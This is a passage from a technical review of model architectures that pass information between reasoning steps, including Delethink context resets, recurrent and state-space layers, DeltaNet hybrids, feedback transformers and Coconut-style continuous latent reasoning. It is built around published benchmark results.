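| Llama 3.1-70B (60.8%) | Llama 3.1-8B (47.8%) | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1-70B (60.8%) | Gemma 3-1B (36.3%) | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |

Longer handovers helped in every pairing, but Llama 3.1-8B did worse with the first quarter of either chain than when it started from scratch. Lu and colleagues conclude that models continue chains from their own family more reliably. Their figures support this only weakly. With three quarters of the large Llama's chain, the small Gemma gained 5.7 points over its own score, while the small Llama gained only 2.3. *CoT-X* (2025), which tested 64 pairings of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, did find consistently better transfer within a family.

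Llama 3.1-8B may fall short of the 70-billion-parameter model because the text omits something the larger model had stored, or because the smaller model is worse at finishing the problem. The remaining gap therefore doesn't measure the value of the lost activations. These experiments provide better evidence that text can be enough than they do about the cause when it falls short.

The most informative test keeps the model and removes its old context. In *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), models reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, a method called Delethink deletes everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens of reasoning and the last few thousand. It then clears the cache and reprocesses the remaining text. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, a question's vectors kept the effect of examples that the model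 could no longer read. Delethink removes even this kind of trace, so anything the model needs from a deleted passage must be in the remaining text.

Models that had never trained this way did it surprisingly well. The table compares Delethink with ordinary reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens for three small versions of DeepSeek-R1. The tests are two years of AIME, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

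| Model size | AIME 2024, ordinary → Delethink | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% → 37.2% | 23.6% → 29.5% | 33.9% → 34.6% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% → 64.1% | 40.5% → 47.1% | 50.7% → 50.2% | 37.9% → 39.7% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% → 71.8% | 52.8% → 52.5% | 55.6% → 57.5% | 51.5% → 52.2% |

The gains do not show that forgetting improves reasoning, because the methods extended reasoning in different ways and Delethink tended to produce longer chains, perhaps because a short context resembles one with room to continue. Aghajohari and colleagues made a fairer comparison using reinforcement learning, with the same limit of 24,000 reasoning tokens for both methods. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Delethink matched or slightly beat the one that kept its full context. After further training with a limit of 96,000 tokens, it solved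 49% of the AIME 2024 problems with chains that averaged 36,000 tokens, though it could attend to no more than about 8,000 of them at a time.

The researchers also varied how much text survived each reset. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, the R1 models did about equally well whether they kept 7,000 tokens or only 1,000. A thousand tokens can hold at most about 17,000 bits, less than half the capacity of one residual vector in Gemma 3-4B. So for these problems, nearly everything the model needed from tens of thousands of tokens of earlier work fitted into 1,000 tokens. This is some evidence against the view that reasoning needs to pass on huge amounts of information, although the model still had the full cache within each chunk.

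Other models and tasks needed more context. Qwen3-30B did better when it kept more text, and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS needed chunks of 16,000 tokens to come close to its usual scores. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the R1 models rarely finished. Crosswords were harder because the solver has to remember every word it has filled in. Delethink roughly matched ordinary reasoning on 7-by-7 grids but did worse on 14-by-14 ones.

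Delethink removes the words along with the vectors, so these failures do not show that the old activations were important. A model that has lost half its crossword answers would struggle even if it relied little on its cache. Aghajohari and colleagues mention a version that would carry cached vectors across each reset in place of text. Comparing that version with Delethink would show how much the vectors add to the words, but the team has not built it, partly because current software for training and running models does not support it.

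## Recurrent networks: a state carried from token to token

A written chain of thought returns one token to the first layer after each pass. A recurrent network carries a vector from token to token instead, and never has to write it out. A classical recurrent layer computes

$s_t = \tanh(W s_{t-1} + U x_t)$

where $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Each state depends on the one before, so a text of $n$ tokens takes $n$ updates in a row. In a network of $L$ such layers, the longest chain has $n + L - 1$ updates, because each link leads either to the next token or to the next layer up. In a plain transformer, the limit is $L$.

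A recurrent network can easily track the five shuffled objects because its state can hold the current row. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) trained small networks on a version of this task. Recurrent networks learned it with a single layer, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

### What a fixed-size state loses

A fixed-size state takes far less memory than a transformer's growing cache. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for a 7-billion-parameter model, using a modern recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet.

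| Type of layer | Memory per layer after 32,768 tokens (MiB, roughly megabytes) |
|---|---|
| Attention with 32 key-value heads | 512 |
| Attention with 8 key-value heads | 128 |
| Attention with 8 key-value heads, last 4,096 tokens only | 16 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 |

With 8 key-value heads, the cache outgrows the recurrent state after just 270 tokens.

A small state makes exact recall difficult. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with its size, and that a model with a fixed-size state cannot. A transformer can copy by finding where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the original, then writing the token that follows them there. A state of $b$ bits can take only $2^b$ values. If there are more possible strings than that, two of them must lead to the same state, and the network cannot tell which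 one to reproduce. The paper also reports that pretrained transformers did far better than fixed-state models at copying and retrieving information from a text.

The counting argument does not fully explain this gap. The Gated DeltaNet layer in the table holds about 8.8 million bits, enough in principle to identify more than 500,000 tokens. To use that capacity, the network would have to learn to encode tokens in its state and recover them exactly, without advance information about which ones it will need.

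*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) also identifies retrieval from the context as the key bottleneck for recurrent networks. A chain of thought does not remove this bottleneck, because when the network starts writing, it has already lost any information its state did not store.

Transformers are weak at state tracking, but they can often compensate by turning it into retrieval. Mozer and colleagues give the example of the "latch" problem from the 1990s, in which a network must detect a piece of information early in a sequence and retain it over a long gap. This problem was a major reason for inventing the LSTM, a recurrent network with a protected memory. It is trivial for a transformer, which can look the information up. Transformers can also split a state into parts, such as the locations of two people in a story, and update each part separately.

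### Why many state-space models gain less than expected

State-space models, a family that includes S4 and Mamba, are recurrent networks without the nonlinear function in the update:

$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$

Unrolling this gives

$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} (A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\, B_j x_j$

A computer can combine these matrices in pairs, as in the shortcut for permutations, so 10,000 tokens take 14 rounds instead of 10,000 consecutive updates. These models can therefore train on a whole text in parallel.

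Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that S4, Mamba and similar state-space models are in TC0, the same class that limits transformers, although many researchers had expected these models to track state as classical recurrent networks do. Constant-depth circuits can compute the product of the matrices across tokens in both S4 and Mamba. In S4, the matrix $A$ is the same at every token, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, $A_t$ varies with the input but is diagonal, so the matrices can be multiplied entry by entry.

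Diagonal matrices, like ordinary numbers, have the same product in any order, so the product cannot encode whether "swap the first two" came before or after "move the last to the front". Stacking more layers helps with short inputs, but a model with any fixed number of layers stays within TC0. An earlier claim that linear models can simulate any recurrent network assumed an unlimited number of layers. As with transformers, the conclusion that these models cannot track five objects depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

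In experiments, neither S4 nor the layer used in Mamba learned to compose permutations of five objects with a fixed number of layers. They also did worse than recurrent networks on some easier tasks, where the theory does not settle whether they can succeed. The limit proved by the theorem is therefore not the only reason for their difficulties.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show that the same problem arises in chess when the notation gives only each move's starting and ending squares, in programs that swap variables, and in stories in which people trade possessions. These are worst cases, since most stories don't rearrange five things hundreds of times.

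Their remedy is to let each token choose a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. To swap the first two of three cups, the model can use

$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$

and products of such matrices do depend on the order. A network with this change learned to compose permutations in one layer, and it could still train in parallel. In 2024, nobody knew whether such a design would work in a large language model.

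### Hybrids of recurrence and attention

Gated DeltaNet comes close to this remedy without needing a full matrix of new numbers at every token. The version in Olmo Hybrid updates a matrix $S$, its state, by

$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1} (I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top$

and outputs $S_t q_t$. The key $k_t$ has length 1, $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the token. The last term stores the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$. The rest of the formula fades the old state and changes what it held under that key.

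The factor of 2 lets the layer swap things. If $k = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta$ is close to 1, the update is approximately $I - 2kk^\top$, the matrix above that swaps the first two cups. Without the 2, the same key averages the first two entries, so the state no longer distinguishes the first two cups. In linear algebra terms, the 2 allows negative eigenvalues, so an update can reverse a direction as well as shrink it.

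According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use versions without this extension. These models' recurrent layers save memory but cannot swap two entries in one update. Mozer and colleagues name RWKV-7 and PaTH attention as other designs that track state better than an ordinary transformer and remain competitive as language models.

Gated DeltaNet still has trouble with recall. In Olmo Hybrid, each key has 96 numbers, so each head can store at most 96 independent keys before their values start to interfere. Merrill and colleagues therefore kept one of every four attention layers in Olmo 3, an ordinary transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced the other three with Gated DeltaNet.

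They also prove that such a hybrid can solve problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. For example, a program might shuffle five variables many times, then use one of them to pick an entry from a long list. The recurrent layers can track the shuffling, and attention can fetch the entry. The attention half of the proof depends on an unproven conjecture. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives limits for each kind of layer without such a conjecture.

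The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. After the main stage of training, the hybrid was better than Olmo 3 at maths but worse at code. After a second stage, it led in all five groups of tests, by 0.8 to 3.6 points.

It also did better on long texts. The table gives scores on RULER, which includes tests of finding information in long inputs. YaRN and DroPE are methods of adapting a trained model to longer texts.

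| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The layers that Gated DeltaNet replaced could attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, so the hybrid's advantage on longer texts doesn't show that recurrence is better than attention at recall. At 4,000 tokens, where those layers could attend to the whole text, the transformer did better. More than half of the hybrid's 14-point lead at 64,000 tokens comes from DroPE.

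The savings in training are good evidence that hybrids make better language models, but weaker evidence about their reasoning. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious why the ability to solve formal puzzles should help on MMLU, and propose a theory to explain it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters that differ only in their recurrent layers, but its large-scale tests cover knowledge, code, maths and common sense, and don't specifically test state tracking.

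### Adding feedback to attention

Gated DeltaNet passes its state only to the same layer at the next token, so a hybrid still has no route from late layers to early ones. The Feedback Transformer, from *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020), adds one. After processing a token, it sums the results of all its layers into a single memory vector $m_t$. Every layer attends to these vectors at later tokens, so layer 1 can read what the last layer computed one token earlier. The model also stores only one set of keys and values per token, while an ordinary transformer stores one for every layer.

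In the Recurrent Transformer of Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, each layer keeps its own keys and values but computes them from its output instead of its input:

| | Plain transformer | Recurrent Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Key stored at token $t$, layer $l$ | $W_K^l\, x_t^l$ | $W_K^l\, x_t^{l+1}$ |
| Value stored at token $t$, layer $l$ | $W_V^l\, x_t^l$ | $W_V^l\, x_t^{l+1}$ |

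A layer can't compute its output for the current token until attention at that token has finished. During attention, it therefore uses a temporary key and value computed from its input for that token. It then computes the permanent pair from its output and stores it for later tokens.

This small change removes the duplication that Lunt complained about. If layer $n$ computes that a passage is political, it can read that result at the next token, though it still cannot read results from layer $n+10$. The two designs therefore allow very different amounts of serial computation.

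| Design | What layer $l$ can read at earlier tokens | Longest chain over $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | Results of layers below $l$ | $L$ |
| Recurrent Transformer | Results of layers up to and including $l$ | $n + L - 1$ |
| Feedback Transformer | Results of all layers | $n \times L$ |

Oncescu and colleagues prove that a Recurrent Transformer can reproduce any plain transformer, leaving aside rescaling, if it is three times as wide. When its attention concentrates on the previous token, it behaves like a recurrent network. It can therefore combine sequential updates with exact lookup of earlier tokens.

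They trained small models on ordinary web text and measured their prediction error. The models in each column have about the same number of parameters, so those with fewer layers are wider.

| Model | Layers | Error at 150 million parameters | Error at 300 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6 | 3.097 | 2.917 |
| Transformer | 12 | 3.067 | 2.896 |
| Transformer | 24 | not reported | 2.892 |
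| Recurrent Transformer | 6 | 3.049 | 2.860 |
| Recurrent Transformer | 12 | 3.046 | 2.867 |

At 300 million parameters, adding recurrence to a six-layer model reduced the error by 0.057, more than twice the gain from spreading the same parameters over 24 layers. The six-layer version would also need about 30% less cache than a 12-layer model. But the 12-layer Recurrent Transformer trained about three times slower than its plain counterpart, processing 42,000 tokens per second instead of 132,000. The plain model could have trained on about three times as much text in the same time, and the experiment does not show which model would then be better.

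The results are also weak evidence about reasoning, because accuracy on most of the six multiple-choice tests was close to chance and the training texts were only 512 tokens long. On artificial tasks such as copying, a single recurrent layer did much better than a single ordinary layer, except on a compression task where neither got whole sequences right.

The Bottlenecked Transformer (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) changes the cache less often. It adds a second, smaller network to a trained language model. Whenever the model finishes a line of written reasoning, this network rewrites the keys and values of the recent tokens and of the 32 earlier tokens they attended to most. Unlike ordinary attention, this network can use later tokens to revise what the cache holds for earlier ones.

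The argument for rewriting the cache is that ordinary training encourages a model to keep everything that helped it predict earlier words, even if later steps don't need it. A recurrent network has to compress its past at every token. Oomerjee and colleagues want some of the benefit of that compression without shrinking the cache, so they train the second network only to improve prediction of the next line of reasoning.

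The second network has a separate block for each layer of the main model, and each block changes only that layer's keys and values. The network therefore doesn't send results from late layers to early ones. But each rewrite can build on an earlier rewrite in the same layer, so the longest possible chain grows with each line of reasoning.

Four small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) mostly improved on seven tests of maths and logic. The largest gain was Llama 3.2 1B's, from 38.0% to 44.6% on simple maths word problems. On the harder MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, from 31.88% to 31.96%. A few scores fell, especially on Chinese exam questions.

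The researchers also compared the method with further ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. Rewriting usually did better on four of the seven tests, but ordinary training tended to do better on MATH. None of these comparisons gave the ordinary model as many extra parameters, so the second network may help partly by adding capacity. The second network clearly changed the stored values, which later tokens retrieve, mainly in the earliest layers. It left the keys, which later tokens use to find those values, almost unchanged.

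### The price of training

Linear recurrent networks can train in parallel, as transformers do, because two updates in a row combine into one update of the same form. Nonlinear updates generally don't combine this way, so the computer must finish token 499 before starting token 500, even though it already has both tokens. Mozer and colleagues argue that any model able to track an arbitrary state indefinitely must be trained sequentially in this way, and that a network that trains fully in parallel will always have some limit on how it can update its state.

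Oncescu and colleagues reduce the amount of data the Recurrent Transformer moves in memory from proportional to $N^2$ to proportional to $N \log N$, where $N$ is the length of the text. All the queries within a layer depend only on that layer's input, so the computer can prepare them in advance and apply each new key and value to several future queries at once. The Feedback Transformer cannot use this method because the queries in its lower layers depend on what the upper layers produced at the previous token.

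The feed-forward blocks still have to process one position at a time. To keep the hardware busy, Oncescu and colleagues trained on 512 texts in parallel, each 512 tokens long, or about 262,000 tokens per batch. Beyond about that size, larger batches make learning less efficient for models of this size. A batch of 512 texts with 32,768 tokens each would contain almost 17 million tokens. Larger models might tolerate bigger batches, but long texts would clearly make it harder to stay within the limit.

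Recurrence can also make learning unstable. Training adjusts a network by working out how a change at an early step would affect later results. In a classical recurrent network, this effect passes through every state in between. If each step multiplies the effect by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold. Keeping training stable usually means letting information from distant steps fade.

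Attention helps because every token also has a direct connection to every earlier one. For a simplified Recurrent Transformer with one layer, Oncescu and colleagues calculate how much the first token's input $x_1$ affects the output $z_k$ at a later token $k$:

$\dfrac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_1} = \dfrac{1}{k!} \sum_{r=1}^{k} c(k,r)\, (\alpha V)^r$

Here $V$ is the matrix that produces the values, $\alpha$ scales the layer's contribution, and $c(k,r)$ is the number of permutations of $k$ objects with exactly $r$ cycles. Larger values of $r$ correspond to longer paths through intermediate tokens. The term for $r = 1$ is $\alpha V / k$, the same direct effect as in a plain transformer, so recurrence adds longer paths and keeps the direct one. If the eigenvalues of $\alpha V$ are smaller than 1, the total does not explode.

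The calculation leaves out normalisation and assumes that attention weights all earlier tokens equally. The researchers found that longer paths had less effect in real training. The model can form a chain as long as the text, but it may not learn to use one.

Depth also limits how quickly a training run can process its data. If a layer takes 10 microseconds, a 100-layer Feedback Transformer would need at least 10 seconds to read a 10,000-token text, while a plain transformer with enough hardware could do it in about a millisecond. More processors do not shorten the 10 seconds, because each step needs the result of the previous one. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that training runs rarely last more than six months, so a run completes fewer batches if each one takes longer. Developers can make each batch larger, but beyond a certain size this helps much less.

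Passing the state less often would reduce all these drawbacks. Oncescu and colleagues suggest feedback between blocks of tokens, and Mozer and colleagues suggest feedback between sentences. If the state moves forward once every 20 tokens, a text of 10,000 tokens takes 500 rounds instead of 10,000, but the model gets one-twentieth as many chances to build on its earlier results.

### What reinforcement learning changes

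The parallelism argument against recurrence is strongest when most training consists of predicting known text. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate its own answer, and even a transformer does this one token at a time, so feeding a state back into the model adds little delay.

Developers now use a larger share of their training computation on this stage. In *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, Arike writes that companies used to use about 100 times as much computation for pretraining, the initial training on text, as for everything after it. xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in 2025 seemed to imply that the two amounts had become equal.

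A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose feedback makes pretraining three times as expensive, as the speeds of the Recurrent Transformer suggest, and adds nothing to later training. If $P$ and $R$ are the ordinary costs of the two stages, the total rises by a factor of

$\dfrac{3P + R}{P + R}$

A model's cost is multiplied by 2.98 when pretraining costs 100 times as much as later training, by 2 when they cost the same, and by about 1.2 if reinforcement learning costs ten times as much as pretraining. Equal spending therefore weakens the objection considerably, but a developer would still need a large benefit to justify doubling the cost.

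Feedback also slows reinforcement learning, contrary to the assumption that it adds no time. Once a transformer has written an answer, training can process all the tokens in parallel to work out how to adjust the weights. With nonlinear feedback, training has to work backwards through the chain of states, or cut the chain short and lose information about distant effects. Oncescu and colleagues moved much of this calculation out of the token-by-token loop, but part of it remains sequential. A model with nonlinear feedback also has to read prompts, documents and tool output one token at a time, whereas a transformer reads them in parallel. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens of code this way before writing 1,000 would lose most of the speed advantage of parallel processing.

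Developers could avoid slow pretraining by training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence in a later stage, as Mozer and colleagues propose. Their proposal also computes gradients over a shortened chain of steps. The model would then have much less training in which to learn what information to feed back. Reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer, which provides little information about which of the thousands of hidden vectors helped. Arike notes that neither shortened chains nor a late switch to recurrence had worked at scale when he wrote.

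## Continuous chains of thought

The recurrent designs take a lot of compute to train because they change how a network handles every token. A continuous chain of thought is a smaller change. Developers fine-tune a pretrained transformer, without changing the structure of its layers, to take its own final vector as input instead of a written token while it reasons. The best-known method is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

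### How Coconut works

Coconut switches between two modes. In language mode, the model writes tokens as usual. A special marker after the question starts latent mode, in which the software doesn't choose a token and passes the final vector straight to the first layer at the next position. Instead of a token's vector $E[y_{t+1}]$, layer 1 receives

$x_{t+1}^1 = \text{Norm}(x_t^{L+1})$

Norm is the rescaling the model already applies after its last layer, and it keeps the vector small enough to use as an input. A second marker returns the model to language mode. Hao and colleagues tried training a classifier to decide when to switch back, but a fixed number of latent steps worked about as well, so they mostly used that.

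Each latent step in Coconut is a full forward pass at a new position, so every layer computes a key and a value there that later positions can attend to. Coconut thus keeps everything that attention retains in an ordinary transformer, and also feeds the last layer's output into the first layer at the next step. The marker that ends latent mode always has the same input vector, so the answer can depend on the latent steps only through their cached keys and values.

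A latent step adds as much depth as a written token. With six of either, a 12-layer model can build a chain of up to 84 results before it starts its answer. But a latent step passes the whole final vector back to layer 1, and that vector can hold much more information than a single token.

The model learns this in stages, starting from written chains of thought. For maths problems, each stage replaces one more written step with two latent steps, and the last stage removes any remaining written reasoning.

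| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer, 300 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 1 | 2 latent steps; 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 2 | 4 latent steps; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 3 | 6 latent steps; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 4 | 6 latent steps |

Training scores the model only on the remaining text, so a latent vector doesn't have to encode the equation it replaced. The model could in principle find a more useful representation than the written equation, but it still needs the written steps as a guide during training. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained directly on the final format, accuracy on these maths problems was 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model that answered without any reasoning.

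### What Coconut scored

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2 on three benchmarks. GSM8k contains school maths problems, while ProntoQA and ProsQA contain questions about invented categories, as in "Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. Tom is a terpus." The team designed ProsQA to require planning, and it has more dead ends than ProntoQA. The last two rows of the table show control versions with the same staged training. One replaces the latent steps with identical filler tokens, called "pause" tokens, and the other has nothing in their place.

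| GPT-2 version | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Staged training with pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Staged training with nothing added | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

Coconut beats written reasoning by nearly 20 points on ProsQA, but a control with no latent steps achieves almost all of that gain. The staged training seems to teach the model to solve these problems in a single pass.

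The GSM8k results are better evidence for feedback. Pause tokens, which give the model extra positions for computation, raised accuracy by only 2.5 points. Latent steps in the same places raised it by another 10 points, and they differ from pause tokens mainly in feeding a late layer's result back to the first layer. Written reasoning was still 8.8 points more accurate than Coconut, but it used about 25 tokens and took 0.26 seconds per problem, compared with 0.09 seconds for Coconut.

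Zhang, Tang and colleagues reproduced the GPT-2 results in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), where Coconut scored 34.2%, 99.9% and 96.3%. Coconut helped larger models less. On GSM8k, it beat direct answering by 5.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but by only 1.4 points with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models adapt less easily because they have had so much more training on language. They don't report how well these two models did with written chains.

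### Several search paths in one vector

Each step in a written chain follows one option, but a latent vector can represent a mixture of several. Hao and colleagues looked for such mixtures by switching the model back to text after one or two latent steps and measuring the probability of each possible next category. In one ProsQA problem, "lempus" was the most probable category after the first latent step, at 33%. After the second, "rorpus" had 87%. The model could reach "rorpus" only through a different category, "grimpus", so the first latent vector had kept that path open even though "lempus" was more probable. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all the options one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on.

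The probabilities alone are weak evidence of a search. Any language model spreads probability over several possible next words, and this can simply mean it is uncertain.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues make this idea precise in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025). In their task, the prompt lists the one-way links in a network and names a starting node and two possible destinations, only one of which can be reached from the start. They prove that a two-layer transformer can find the reachable destination in $D$ latent steps, where $D$ is the network's diameter, the largest number of links on a shortest path between any two connected nodes.

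Let $V_c$ be the set of nodes within $c$ links of the start, and let $u_v$ be the vector for node $v$. In their construction, the latent vector after $c$ steps is

$h_c = \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$

The first layer copies the two nodes at the ends of each link into the vector at the token that marks that link. In the second layer, the latent vector's query matches every link that starts at a node it contains, so attention sums the nodes at the other ends of those links. The feed-forward block then removes weak entries, which are noise, and makes the remaining weights equal.

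Take a network with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→H, and ask whether A leads to F or to H.

| Latent steps | New links followed | Latent vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $u_A$ |
| 1 | A→B, A→C | $(u_A + u_B + u_C)/\sqrt{3}$ |
| 2 | B→D, C→E | $(u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E)/\sqrt{5}$ |
| 3 | E→F | $(u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E + u_F)/\sqrt{6}$ |

The node vectors are at right angles to one another, so the last latent vector has an inner product of $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ with $u_F$ and 0 with $u_H$, and the model answers F. A written chain that followed A→B→D would hit a dead end and have to go back. A chain could cover both branches by naming B, C, D, E and F in turn, but that takes five tokens instead of three latent steps, and the difference grows as the network branches more.

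For a network of $n$ nodes, the best known method with written steps and a fixed number of layers takes on the order of $n^2$ steps. With 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10, that is about a million written steps, compared with 10 latent ones. However, *Reasoning by Superposition* leaves open whether written chains need that many. A plain transformer can also solve the problem without any chain if its depth grows with the logarithm of $n$, though the known method uses a huge number of blank tokens.

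The proof also assumes vectors about as wide as the vocabulary, so that every node has its own direction. Real vectors are much narrower, although directions that are nearly at right angles may be good enough. Each node's weight in the vector also shrinks as the search reaches more nodes. With 10,000 reachable nodes, each weight is 0.01, which noise could easily hide.

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on a subset of ProsQA to see whether it would learn this solution. The model was almost always right when it used latent steps. Versions that wrote out a chain or answered directly scored about 75% (guessing would give 50%), and a 12-layer model with written chains reached only 83%. The latent vectors were more similar to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, although the training data showed only one correct path per problem.

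The trained model searched less evenly than the one in the proof, mostly following promising paths and giving the others a little weight. At the fourth latent step, links on the correct path had an average attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.29 for all reachable links and 0.12 for unreachable ones.

### Whether models need their latent steps

A model that can search in its latent steps may still solve a problem without them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with Coconut and with CODI, a later method that teaches latent reasoning by imitating written reasoning. They cut the latent chains short by inserting the end marker early. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models rarely needed any of their six latent steps to reach the answer they gave with all six. Models with written chains needed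 47% to 98% of their steps.

This is strong evidence against the claim that Coconut solves these benchmarks by searching through its latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that a search might take place while the model reads the question. That is plausible for GPT-2, whose 12 layers may be enough to follow a path of three to six links. A two-layer model is much less able to do this, which may be why latent steps appeared to help it much more. But the two-layer model that answered directly wasn't trained in stages, so some of the difference may come from training here too.

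On GSM8k, all the models needed at least some of their latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer directly, write a chain of thought or use latent steps, so that all three modes shared the same weights and training data. On the two logic benchmarks, latent reasoning and direct answers scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The table shows the results on the maths problems.

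| Method and model | Latent steps compared with direct answer | Latent steps compared with written chain |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 points | −19.2 points |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | +0.9 | −29.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | −2.4 | −19.9 |

An earlier experiment with the same design was more favourable to latent steps. A CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 36.7% on GSM8k with direct answers, 42.1% with a written chain and 41.6% with latent steps. On MultiArith, an easier set of maths problems, it scored 67.8% with direct answers, 80.4% with a written chain and 83.3% with latent steps. The experiments differed in training data and other details, so the benefit of latent steps seems to depend heavily on how the model learned to use them.

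Zhang and colleagues tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters by replacing each model's reasoning on a question with its reasoning on a different question. If the model relies on its reasoning, its accuracy should fall. The table shows accuracy on MMLU before and after the swap.

| Model | Written chain | Latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
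| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

They conclude that latent steps are placeholders and that Coconut only appears to reason. The swap shows that these models could do without their latent steps. But the models had learned latent reasoning from ProntoQA, a benchmark on which models barely need it, and were then tested on unrelated knowledge questions, so the result is weak evidence about a model whose training made the latent steps necessary.

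The same team found that Coconut can learn bad shortcuts. When they trained Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions for which the right answer was usually C, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after balanced training. However, they didn't use the same biased questions to train a matching model that writes out its reasoning, so the shortcut may come from the data and not from latent reasoning.

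Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, asked whether latent vectors do more than provide extra computation. In their design, a second network reads a language model's cache and passes back several latent vectors. As a control, they trained a single model with the same number of learned vectors added to its input. These "soft embeddings" are the same for every question, so they work much like trained filler tokens.

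With GPT-2, the pair of networks scored 31.5% on GSM8k and the control scored 26.5%. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, the scores were 38.6% and 38.5%. Adding more latent vectors rarely helped and sometimes hurt. The vectors also overlapped heavily. After general training on text, the directions that described one vector's variation captured an average of 98.7% of another's variation.

This is limited evidence against Coconut because the second network produces all its latent vectors in one pass. They therefore don't form a chain in which each step builds on the last. Coconut's published GSM8k score of 34.1% is also 7.6 points above the soft-embedding control, which fits the 10-point gain over pause tokens in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

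Coda-Forno and colleagues also found a partial remedy for the overlap. They added a training penalty that pushed the latent vectors in different directions, then tested the model on a game where it must combine four numbers to reach a target. With 16 latent vectors, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 62.6%, and adding vectors consistently helped. But the penalty made the model worse at predicting ordinary text and had no clear effect on GSM8k.

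### What the latent steps contain

When models do rely on latent steps, the contents are often easy to recognise. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to the latent vectors for a problem in which Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens included 30 (the minutes spent on crosswords), then 40 (the minutes spent on sudokus), then 70 (the total).

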